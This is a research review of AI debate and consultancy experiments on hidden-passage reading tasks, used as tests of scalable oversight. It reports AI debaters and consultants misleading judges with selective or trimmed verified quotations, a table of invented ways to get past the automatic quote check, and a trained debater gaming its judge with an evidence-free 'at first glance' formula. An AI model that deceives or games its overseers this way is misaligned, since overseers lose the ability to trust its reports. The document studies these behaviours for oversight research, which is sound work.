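The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Judges reached 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points, and one more correct verdict in consultancy would have raised the p-value to about 0.07. No other difference in accuracy between the four conditions was significant.

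Other measurements also favoured debate. Human debates took significantly fewer rounds than any other type of session. Michael and colleagues describe them as 68% of the length of consultancies, but this is true only of the number of rounds. The saving in text was only about 11%, because two debaters used more of their allowance than one consultant did. Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately and answering 50%.

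Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in human debate than in human consultancy, with an average gap of 11 percentage points compared with 17. But when judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate had no advantage. The model was poor at finding evidence and often repeated itself, with 35% of the quoted material in its debates having already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant was dishonest and 74% of the time when it was honest, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to detect, while an honest consultant did not fully remove the judge's doubts.

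Michael and colleagues treat the change from GPT-4 to skilled human debaters as an increase in debater ability, and observe that accuracy rose in debate (from 78% to 84%) and fell in consultancy (from 80% to 74%). If that pattern held, debate would become more useful as models improved. This evidence is weak because neither change was significant and, as the researchers acknowledge, training GPT-4 to be honest may have made it an unusually bad liar. The failure of GPT-4 debates is now little evidence about language models in general, because within months human judges in a study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy on debates between models.

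### More quotation, worse verdicts

Human consultants quoted about 11% more of the story per round than two debaters combined, yet their judges made more mistakes. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate, mostly because consultancy sessions had almost 50% more rounds.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, they account for about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts, and judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. Judges would then have sided with the consultant in roughly 64% of sessions, even though consultants were assigned their answers at random. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper on scalable oversight, lists consultancy among the set-ups that may induce automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The consultants in these sessions were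 people, but judges deferred to them in much the same way.

Michael and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence did not help because a judge can trust the claims that accompany quotations less when they come from a consultant than when they come from a debater. A judge has no reason to believe a consultant's unsupported word, so the consultant has to rely on quotation. In a debate, a claim needs less quotation to support it if the opponent does not refute it.

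The two groups' use of space fits this explanation. About 40% of consultants' text was new quotation, compared with 27% of debaters' text. Debaters used more of their space for argument, as one would expect if judges gave their claims more credit. But judges may have caused the difference by pressing consultants for evidence, a practice recommended in the group's feedback sessions. In that case, the amount of quotation would reflect the judges' suspicion and would be little evidence of whether having an opponent makes claims more credible.

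Consultancy was also one-sided in a way the totals don't show. Based on multiplying the averages, a consultant showed the judge about 1,600 characters of the story, while each debater showed about 490. A judge in consultancy therefore saw more than three times as much quotation from the consultant as a judge in debate saw from each debater, and none from anyone arguing for the other answer.

This points to a simpler explanation for debate's advantage: the judge sees what each side considers its best evidence and can compare the two, whether or not anybody refutes anything. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a condition in which judges read cases for both answers from advocates who never see each other's work. The 2023 study had no such condition, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, using small language models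 to argue and a version of GPT-4 to judge. Accuracy improved in stages:

| What the judge model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, side by side | 75% |
| Debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides, and only two came with the opportunity to reply. Single-turn debates, which had no replies, produced verdicts just as accurate as two-turn debates. Those debaters may have been too weak to refute each other well, so replies could still have a larger effect among skilled debaters.

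Human debaters did not answer each other's arguments especially well either. Judges rated them 2.5 out of 5 on this on average, though that was much better than GPT-4's 1.6. The opponent in the 2023 debates probably helped mainly by showing the judge evidence that the other debater had left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better.

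The positive result is also compatible with the negative results from 2022, which tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts from both sides. The 2023 study tested whether having an opponent helps, and it did not include judges who saw both debaters' quotations without the arguments.

### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages fit 25 mistaken verdicts in consultancy and 24 in debate, so each mistake counts for about four percentage points. These were the main causes:

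| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence when it was needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
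| Debater did not respond to the other side | 0% | 21% |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% |
| Question or marked answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| Judge stopped immediately after switching sides | 4% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 4% | 8% |

These shares of errors are not directly comparable because debates led to fewer errors in total, so they do not show that judges pay less attention in debates. Across all sessions, a judge missed a clear honest argument in about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies, which is practically the same.

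Selective quotation is most effective when decisive evidence never reaches the judge. In about 14% of all consultancies, and so perhaps a quarter of those with a dishonest consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer after failing to get the consultant to reveal a decisive passage. On the question of why a spy named Pashkov sold weapons, a human debate led the judge to the correct answer, but a human consultancy about the same story did not. Careful questioning sometimes drew out such passages, but the researchers expect this to become harder when there is more evidence or the consultant is better at hiding it.

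Debate reduced this problem but did not remove it. In about 7% of debates, the judge decided incorrectly after the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. The cause is different, since the honest debater had every reason to show that evidence but either overlooked it or chose something weaker. The effect on the judge is similar because the dishonest debater's selection of quotations goes uncorrected.

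Michael and colleagues find this encouraging, because such errors should become rarer as debaters improve. They add that dishonest debaters would improve too, so only further experiments can show which side gains more. Skill also cannot fully overcome the limit of 45 words per turn. A debater who knows exactly which scene settles the question may still have to spread it over several rounds, and the judge may stop before the end.

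Judges stopped too soon in a third of the debates that went wrong. Six ended after the opening statements, before either side could reply, and two ended as soon as the judge had changed sides. One of these debates was about whether the narrator of a story called *The Avenger*, who kills a man in the opening scene, is torn by emotion or ruled entirely by cold logic. The honest debater quoted a tear running down the narrator's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted the narrator calling himself a being of logic and added fragments about not comprehending fear or love, with a few words missing between them. The judge thought the honest case relied too heavily on the start of the story and stopped after one round, 70% sure of the wrong answer. Another turn would have let the honest debater fill in the missing words.

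The researchers propose requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of mind by the judge. They also suggest larger rewards for accuracy, though the scoring formula already made another round worthwhile for most uncertain judges. They suspect that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, which they had not allowed for.

If an extra round had corrected all eight of these errors, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%, close to the 92.5% ceiling that the researchers estimated from debaters' opinions of whether the marked answers were right. Assuming that an extra round would correct all eight is optimistic, though, because many errors had several causes. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them, which suggests that care and skill make a difference. In *Adversarial Scalable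 Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the same year, the speaker said that after the project's many months of intensive work, there might be little "low-hanging fruit" left on QuALITY.

False statements by honest debaters, who argue for the correct answer, contributed to two wrong verdicts in debate. In at least one session, an honest debater lied deliberately because it seemed a good way to win. The dishonest debater pointed out the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. A judge who punishes lying can therefore be misled if the honest debater is the one caught.

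### What the study could not control or test

The four conditions started at different times. The researchers collected human debates from February 2023, devised consultancy only in June, and added GPT-4 in July, while participants joined and left. By then the participants had months of practice with debates and were still learning to judge consultancies, which could have widened the gap between the two, but the feedback sessions concentrated on the new conditions, which could have narrowed it.

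Michael and colleagues checked for some of these problems. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was still barely significant (p = 0.049), with the odds of a correct verdict about twice as high in debate. They found little sign that particular stories or questions determined the outcomes. These checks cannot make up for the small samples or the difference in timing.

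The judges also began with no strong opinion about the answer, which is unusual outside an experiment. Later studies without a hidden passage tested people who had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covered people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and found that debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy in both groups, most clearly among those with mainstream views. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy on scientific and technological questions from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. An opponent therefore still helps judges who have prior opinions, although more than 40% of the verdicts in the second study were wrong.

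Reading comprehension is also only one kind of task. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this and later experiments, Michael (2024) cited the use of a single domain as a caveat and pointed to disappointing results from Google DeepMind on questions without a source text.

The most serious uncertainty is about dishonest strategies that nobody tried. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may have failed to discover the best ways to mislead a judge, or may have given up too easily. There is some evidence that they gave up too easily. In one of five human debates the researchers picked at random for publication, the dishonest debater used an entire turn to ask for the judge's vote because it would make them happy.

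The researchers also saw little of a strategy that had troubled earlier debates about physics problems, in which a debater makes an argument with so many parts that the opponent cannot find the faulty step, despite knowing the argument is wrong. The use of stories and short turns may explain this as much as the strength of debate does. It is hard to tell from transcripts whether a dishonest debater missed a winning strategy, because a reader has to imagine the strategy, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. The researchers thought a proper search for such strategies might have to wait until developers had AI systems that could debate well and could train them hard to win.

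## Language-model debaters and the automatic quote check (2023–2024)

In the New York University study, GPT-4 debaters quoted little and repeated themselves. Within months, Khan and colleagues got much better debates from GPT-4-Turbo, which they considered the most capable model at the time. They ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, again using QuALITY stories hidden from the judges, who included both people and models. Far stronger models have since replaced all of these models.

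### How the software checks a quotation

The check works as follows:

1. The debater writes an argument and puts each quotation between an opening and a closing tag.
2. The software converts the quotation and the story to lower case and removes all punctuation from both.
3. It searches the story for the exact string of characters in the quotation.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation verified. If not, it labels the quotation unverified.

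Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The software ignores text in ordinary quotation marks without the tags, and Khan and colleagues told model judges to distrust such text.

The check removes punctuation, presumably so that a misplaced comma doesn't make an accurate quotation fail. Otherwise the match is strict, and a single skipped word makes it fail. Kenton and colleagues, who used nearly the same check, published a debate about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater assigned the wrong answer, "yes", quoted the article as saying that "The common bile duct... is formed by the union" of the cystic duct and another duct. The dots replaced a few harmless words about the duct's location, so the software labelled the quotation unverified.

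The main fault was in the reasoning, which treated two ducts that join to form a third as if they were the third. If the debater had started the quotation after the dots, it would have passed the quote check, but the argument would have been just as wrong.

### What the check lets through

The published description of the software implies that the quote check has several blind spots. The examples below are invented to illustrate them, and Khan and colleagues did not report these cases.

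| In the story | Excerpt that should pass | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| "The captain," said Orlo, "was lying." | The captain said Orlo was lying. | Who accused whom |
| "You trust Orlo?" | You trust Orlo. | The fact that it was a question |
| "Orlo saved the ship," said Orlo's mother. | Orlo saved the ship | The speaker |
| She would trust Orlo if he stopped lying. | She would trust Orlo | The condition |
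| It was unlikely that she would trust Orlo. | likely that she would trust Orlo | The denial |

The last example works only if the software accepts part of a word, and the description includes no rule against that. In the first two examples, the judge sees the debater's punctuation in a quotation labeled as verified, because the software removes punctuation only for the comparison.

The procedure also sets no minimum length for quotations, so a single word such as "yes" passes if it occurs anywhere in the story. The software checks each quotation separately and does not show where it came from. A debater can therefore present excerpts in any order, or use a phrase from one scene as though it belonged to another. Michael and colleagues' interface for human debaters listed quotations in story order, which made this harder.

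If too few of a model's drafts met the word limit, the software cut an overlong one. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the software added a closing tag so that the remaining part could still go through the check. A note at the end of the argument showed that the text had been cut.

Lost punctuation probably mattered little, since GPT-4-Turbo had no particular reason to look for such tricks. Quotations that didn't identify the speaker did cause trouble. In one debate about a man's business in Tangier, the judge could not tell which of two characters had spoken a verified line. Stricter matching could restore a question mark but not a sentence that the debater chose to leave out.

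### What the debaters and the judge were supposed to do

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. They told the debaters that verified quotations were crucial, that the judge would penalise unverified ones, and that repeating a quotation brought no advantage. A debater would also gain points for exposing misleading quotations from the opponent. In the first round, each model privately planned its argument and picked the best quotations for it. In the second, each model looked for quotations that would disprove the other side.

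The researchers assigned both debaters to win and did not tell the dishonest one to mislead. They had tried giving it tips on deception, but models given these tips often admitted that they were defending the wrong answer. Any selective quotation in the main experiment therefore came from the assignment to win.

Consultants were also advised to "select quotes cautiously", so that the quotations favoured their own answer over the other, and to remember that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Debaters got this advice only in interactive debates, where the judge could ask questions between rounds, and not in static debates, where the judge read the finished transcript.

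This difference makes the comparison between static debate and consultancy less reliable, because a dishonest consultant had more explicit permission to mislead than a dishonest debater. In the interactive versions, both received the same advice. Debate still did better, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048, compared with 0.001 for the static versions).

In some other runs, a second model read each draft argument and suggested improvements. Khan and colleagues instructed this critic to tell the debater to remove any quotation that accidentally supported the opponent, and to suggest a replacement. This is the clearest instruction to select evidence in the published prompts. The debaters that produced the main results did not use a critic. They wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

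The model judge's prompt was almost entirely about whether quotations were real. It instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations and to consider, on that basis, whether it could trust each debater's arguments. It did not warn the judge that a verified quotation might be cut short or taken out of context. The debaters expected a reward for exposing misleading quotations, but the judge's prompt did not mention one.

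With the first prompts, the judge believed quotations labelled unverified as readily as those labelled verified. The researchers wrote a stricter prompt to make it pay attention to the labels, and tested it on 150 questions by relabelling one debater's verified quotations as unverified. The judge's accuracy was high when they relabelled the dishonest debater's quotations and low when they relabelled the honest debater's.

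The quoted words stayed the same in these tests, so the label alone changed the verdicts. The check can deter invented quotations only if judges respond to the label in this way. But that response also helps a dishonest debater who quotes accurately.

### Accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo debaters

Debates lasted three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time. Each argument could run to 150 words, or 300 for a consultant, so every transcript had at most 900 words. Unlike the human debaters, the models had no separate quote budget. The word limit restricted quoting instead, because every quoted word left less room for argument.

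The human judges were 21 paid workers, chosen from 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main test.

| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a model that had only the question and one that had the text. People with debates came close to the 89% that Pang and colleagues reported for readers with unlimited time, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to exceed 89% on their filtered questions. The naive figure for people came from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

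The model judges' score of 54% in consultancy is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by always believing the consultant. The model judges were only 8 percentage points more likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 56 points for human judges. Even after asking questions, the model judges could hardly distinguish an honest selection of quotations from a dishonest one.

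Letting the judge ask questions did not improve accuracy either. Human judges did equally well in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to the points that seem most doubtful. The extra advice to put winning above honesty may have cancelled some of the benefit. Model judges did slightly worse in interactive debates.

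In the New York University study, judges of debates between people were overconfident, but the human judges of these model debates were too cautious. When Khan and colleagues kept only the static-debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. Model judges were consistently overconfident.

Pooling verdicts helped even more. When the researchers combined several people's answers to the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a newly generated debate with newly chosen quotations, so a decisive passage missing from one transcript could appear in another. The researchers could not say whether the improvement came mainly from averaging out poor quotation choices or judges' mistakes.

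### Quotations without arguments

In one experiment, Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contribute by running debates and consultancies in three versions, where the players could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, including the judge.

In both debate and consultancy, the judge did worst when it saw only arguments, because players defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It did much better when it saw only quotations than when it saw both. The researchers conclude that any free writing helps the dishonest side. They still allowed both in their main experiments because people find quotations easier to follow alongside arguments, and real uses would probably include both.

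This suggests that selecting quotations is less dangerous than explaining them. A verified line often supports a wrong answer only after the debater has said who is speaking, what has just happened and what the line implies. Without that explanation, the judge has to compare the quotation alone with both answers, and can more easily notice when it fits the wrong one poorly. The bile duct quotation, for example, points to the correct answer without the debater's commentary.

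The result agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with human judges. Selective quotation can still do harm, since single sentences misled people without any argument in the study by Perez and colleagues.

The experiment also does not separate two kinds of free writing, explanations of quotations and plain assertions about the plot, so some of the harm may come from invented context unrelated to any excerpt. And if the word limit stayed the same, players who wrote no arguments had more room to quote, so the judge may have done better partly because they showed it more of the story.

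GPT-4-Turbo may also have been poor at misleading readers with quotations alone. Its developers had trained it to write helpful explanations, not to arrange excerpts so that a reader would draw the wrong conclusion.

### The 161 wrong verdicts

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. These rounded percentages are consistent with 104 errors in consultancy and 57 in debate. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 errors by reading the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. A mistake could have more than one cause.

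| Cause | Consultancy errors | Debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent adequately | – | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
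| Correct answer required large inferences from the text | 4% | 14% |
| Transcript was confusing | 1% | 9% |

The most common problem in consultancy was that the dishonest consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would disprove it. Judges often asked for the contrary evidence and did not get it.

About 77 of roughly 475 consultancies ended in a wrong verdict in this way. That is 16% of the total, or about one in three of those with a dishonest consultant. In the New York University study, the shares for human consultants were about 14% and one in four. A 2023 model with no training as a consultant was therefore already about as effective at withholding evidence as skilled human debaters, though the two studies used different questions and judges.

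Most errors in debate were failures by the honest debater. It often did not use a line in the story that clearly established the correct answer or refuted the opponent, and it tended to repeat quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. This contributed to about 38 wrong verdicts, or 8% of all debates, close to the 7% in which human debaters had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, were the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

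The categories cover mistakes by the judge and the honest debater but not a dishonest debater's misuse of quotations, so these figures do not show how often a trimmed or misleading excerpt caused the mistake. For example, an honest debater who overlooks the decisive line may lose to a misleading excerpt, an unsupported claim or an argument that just sounds better.

In about 15 of the 57 debates that went wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotations, so better searching would not fix the error. Beth Barnes had predicted this problem for questions about what a story implies.

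Model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds of debate, although more rounds should have given the honest debater more chances to find the missing evidence. Accuracy then stayed roughly level for up to six rounds with a strong judge, but fell with weaker judges. Khan and colleagues suspected that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, and thought the honest debater could prevent the decline by finding better quotations. Extra rounds of questions did help the judge in consultancy.

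During an earlier trial, the researchers surveyed their 21 human judges, and 16 replied. Thirteen of those 16 (81%) said they relied mostly on quotations to reach a verdict. Three quarters found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. These answers fit the pattern of errors, although people do not always know what persuaded them. If judges decide mainly by the quotations, a debater who quotes the wrong part of the story will lose many cases that it should win.

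Model judges relied on the labels less consistently. Even with the stricter prompt, they sometimes believed unverified quotations they had been told to distrust. They also favoured longer arguments, even when these were weaker, which was one reason for the word limits.

### The same labels on other texts

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a much wider range of tasks later in 2024. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million calls to language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant in the main experiments. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

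In three of the nine tasks, the judge could not see a text that the other players could quote:

- The *QuALITY* task used the science-fiction stories and the same pool of questions as the earlier study.
- *BoolQ* consists of yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia articles.
- *GPQA-extractive* adapts a set of very difficult science questions. The hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

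The team renamed the tag from "quote" to "passage". With the old name, models often looked for dialogue and ignored the narration, and they failed to quote anything from articles without characters. If GPT-4-Turbo had the same tendency, the tag would have encouraged it to quote dialogue, which is risky evidence when the judge cannot see who is speaking.

Across the three hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or with the question alone. The exception was the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, which did no better with debate than alone. This extends the earlier finding to other texts and models, but the three tasks do not test selective quotation equally well. On *GPQA-extractive*, the dishonest debater has to quote from a text written to explain the correct answer, which contains much less misleading material than a long story does.

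Every judge did best when it could read the text itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information better when it reads it directly than when it gets it through debaters. Debate over verified excerpts therefore makes sense only when it is impractical for the judge to read the document.

The consultants in this study were given the same extra advice as before about picking favourable quotations and putting winning above honesty. The debaters were not, which may again explain some of debate's lead over consultancy.

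Kenton and colleagues also tested versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defends the answer it would choose itself. When the text was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with the consultant would therefore be right 88% of the time, and judges scored higher overall in this form of consultancy than in the matching form of debate.

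When the model believed the wrong answer, the ranking reversed, and judges rejected its claim much more often in debate than in consultancy. An opponent therefore lowers judges' accuracy somewhat when the adviser is right and raises it when the adviser is wrong. How much an opponent helps overall depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which a judge without the text usually cannot know.

### Judges that may already know the story

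If a judge model remembers a story from its training data, it can use that memory to reject a misleading quotation, which a person who had not read the story could not do. An experiment would then understate how effective selective quotation is.

The naive score of 48% in the 2024 study is no better than chance, so the model judge does not seem to have memorized the answers. Human judges scored higher, at 60%, perhaps by inferring answers from the wording or from how such stories usually go.

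A naive score could miss some contamination, because a word-for-word quotation might trigger a model's recall of the surrounding passage even when the question does not. The consultancy results suggest that this did not happen much with GPT-4-Turbo. As the judge, it read several genuine excerpts from each story and was still right only 54% of the time, which would be surprising if the excerpts had triggered recall of the plot.

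Later models may have memorized more, and developers may also have trained them on the published questions and answers. A naive score from early 2024 is no evidence about a 2026 judge model, so each new judge needs its own test. The problem is worse with the Wikipedia articles in *BoolQ*. Kenton and colleagues expected models to have learned many of those facts already and warned that judges might not need the article.

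### Whether a hidden text can stand in for a gap in ability

Kenton and colleagues think that hiding the passage from the judge is too narrow a stand-in for the future gap between people and AI, and two of their reasons concern quotation.

They point out that in the earlier study, quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments. Judges there seem to have benefited more from the quote check than from the debating, and people who supervise superhuman AI may have no comparable tool. They also note that extra rounds did not improve accuracy. Judges may therefore have gained nothing from hearing debaters point out each other's flaws, which is central to the case for debate.

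Their results were less encouraging on five text-only tasks that had no hidden text and included mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate still beat consultancy, but the two judges that best represent weak supervision did little or no better with debate than when answering alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate (p = 0.037), and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1).

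Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on a logic task in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge did not use it. In the story debates, by contrast, most errors involved evidence that the honest debater had failed to present. A protocol that brings the right passage to the judge's attention may therefore do little to help a judge who cannot follow the argument.

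Hiding the text also let Khan and colleagues use their most capable model as the judge, which they thought crucial because trivial features of an argument easily misled weaker models. They expect other fields to have their own checkable evidence. For example, debaters might use simulators in mathematics or cite experimental data in physics. They concede that a stronger model may know things that it cannot cite and no tool can easily verify, and that their results may not carry over to questions that require much more evidence, such as a scientific literature.

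Dan Valentine, a co-author, defended the set-up on the Alignment Forum as a good one for now. The team had spent only a few weeks on tasks without a hidden text before moving to QuALITY, so Valentine did not regard debate's failures on those tasks as strong evidence against it. Valentine proposed a harder test for when GPT-5 came out, in which GPT-5 would debate before a GPT-4 judge that had the same information. If debate did not help the judge on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, that would count against the method.

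Carro and colleagues later ran an experiment of this general kind, in which debate improved the answers of human judges but not those of weaker models. By Valentine's standard, this is a bad sign for using weaker models as judges, though Valentine had different models and questions in mind. It is a better sign for using human judges, even without certified excerpts.

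## What rewarding debaters for winning does to their quotations (2023–2026)

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train AI systems, but most of the debaters described so far were not trained to debate. A debater rewarded for winning may learn to find the passages that settle a question, but it may also learn to select and cut passages so that a wrong answer looks right. A judge who has not read the story may reward either behavior.

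In experiments from 2023 and 2024, pressure to win usually helped the judge when the debater had an opponent, but it made no difference or did harm when a single model argued alone. Successful debaters also quoted more, and their transcripts contain both better evidence and new kinds of misuse.

### The most convincing of sixteen drafts

The simplest way to apply pressure leaves the model as it is and selects among its outputs. Khan and colleagues used a method called best-of-N sampling, with N usually set to 16 for their strongest debaters:

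1. The debater writes 16 drafts of its argument.
2. The software checks and labels the quotations in each draft.
3. A second model, the preference model, reads each draft beside a dummy reply in which the opponent merely insists on its own answer.
4. The draft that makes the preference model most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate.

The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the main judge, and it had no access to the story either. It could favour a draft whose verified quotations seemed to fit the answer, but it could not check whether they were representative. The margins between drafts could be small, as in one published example where it gave one draft a probability above 99.9% and another about 95%.

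The preference model's persuasiveness scores varied more among drafts for wrong answers than among drafts for correct ones. Best-of-N sampling discards the low-scoring drafts, so one might expect it to help the dishonest debater most.

### A tournament of twenty debaters

To find out which side gained more, Khan and colleagues held a tournament. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying the number of drafts and sometimes adding a critic that suggested improvements. Each debater faced four opponents of similar rank on 291 questions, arguing both sides of each. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

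The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated 141 points above Claude 2.1 with a single draft, which corresponds to winning about 69% of the time. They also rated each debater separately for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters.

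Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and this held for three judge models. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side, although the preference model was not given the correct answers.

However, the choice of language model affected a debater's strength more than the number of drafts did, so much of the trend reflects differences between better and worse models. The trend was also weaker when a different model, the GPT-4 base model, picked the drafts, so some of the benefit came from choosing drafts to suit the judge's own preferences.

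Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though the two were 139 rating points apart. Model judges and people are evidently persuaded by somewhat different things.

### Stronger debaters quoted more

Khan and colleagues counted the quotations in a subset of these debates. The same model used more verified quotations on average when it had best-of-N sampling or a critic. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotations. Weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or used ones that matched the story poorly or not at all. Claude models quoted most often but used shorter quotations.

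This is mildly reassuring about trimming, since a longer excerpt usually keeps more of its context. But the judge was told to trust only verified quotations, and the preference model had a similar prompt, so selection would have favoured drafts with more verified text whether or not that text was good evidence. The published counts also combine the honest and dishonest debaters, so they do not show which of the two increased its quoting.

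### Persuasive consultants and the arithmetic of agreement

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge accepted consultants' answers more often and became less accurate as consultants chose from more drafts. This selection helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones, including by deception.

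Part of the decline follows from how often the judge agrees with consultants. Consultants defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who accepts more than half of their answers must accept some wrong ones. If the judge accepts 90% of them, accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if every rejection is correct. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a 2024 study by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reports that the judge in the earlier experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who agrees that often would have low accuracy even if the consultant quoted the passage fairly.

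When two copies of the same model debate, the judge can side with only one, so a general gain in persuasiveness cancels out. The judge's accuracy changes only if one side gains more than the other. This makes debate a better test of whether pressure to win favours the truth, but it can also hide a problem, because accuracy might not change at all if both debaters became equally good at misleading quotation.

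### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning changes a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, whereas best-of-N sampling only selects from what the model already writes. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes using reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 on hidden-passage QuALITY questions.

The debates had one turn, and neither debater saw the other's argument. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed partly because models did not engage with their opponents. Training rewarded the winning argument according to how strongly the judge model preferred it, and penalised the losing argument by the same amount. It also added a score from a separate preference model, but further experiments showed that this score was unnecessary. The judge saw labels marking quotations as verified or unverified, much as in the later study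 by Khan and colleagues.

At first Radhakrishnan trained only the debater and kept the judge fixed, and the debater learned a stylistic trick. When arguing for a wrong answer, it would grant that the other choice might seem correct "at first glance", then say that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured arguments that used this formula, although it contained no evidence. The problem went away when Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time to predict the correct answers.

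That solution needs questions with known answers. In real use, the judge would have to learn on questions people can check and then apply the same standards to questions they cannot check.

With both models in training, accuracy on 500 new questions rose:

| Training step | Judge who read the debate | Naive judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

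Each row averages over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement comes from the judge. Stronger debaters had made the judge more accurate in the tournament, but they did not clearly do so here. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models had limited abilities. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, though it fell less with the most trained judge.

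Debaters could quote as much as they liked. Radhakrishnan was ready to penalise a debater that tried to quote the whole passage, but the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training. After reading about 30 debates blind, Radhakrishnan had the impression that the debater was learning to find the best evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

### Three debates from the trained model

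Radhakrishnan published three transcripts from the strongest debater, which combined the training with best-of-16 sampling. All three contain verified quotations that mislead.

In one debate, the question was where a character called Dan takes another called Blote in a flying machine. The correct answer was a prison, and the wrong one was a time machine factory. The dishonest debater quoted Blote exclaiming that "this must be the assembly area" and admiring the machines' "bar-type construction". This quotation was labelled verified, although Blote was mistaken and was evidently looking at the bars of a prison. The honest debater quoted the decisive passage, in which the machine passes through a barred door, but the software labelled that quotation unverified, which favoured the dishonest debater.

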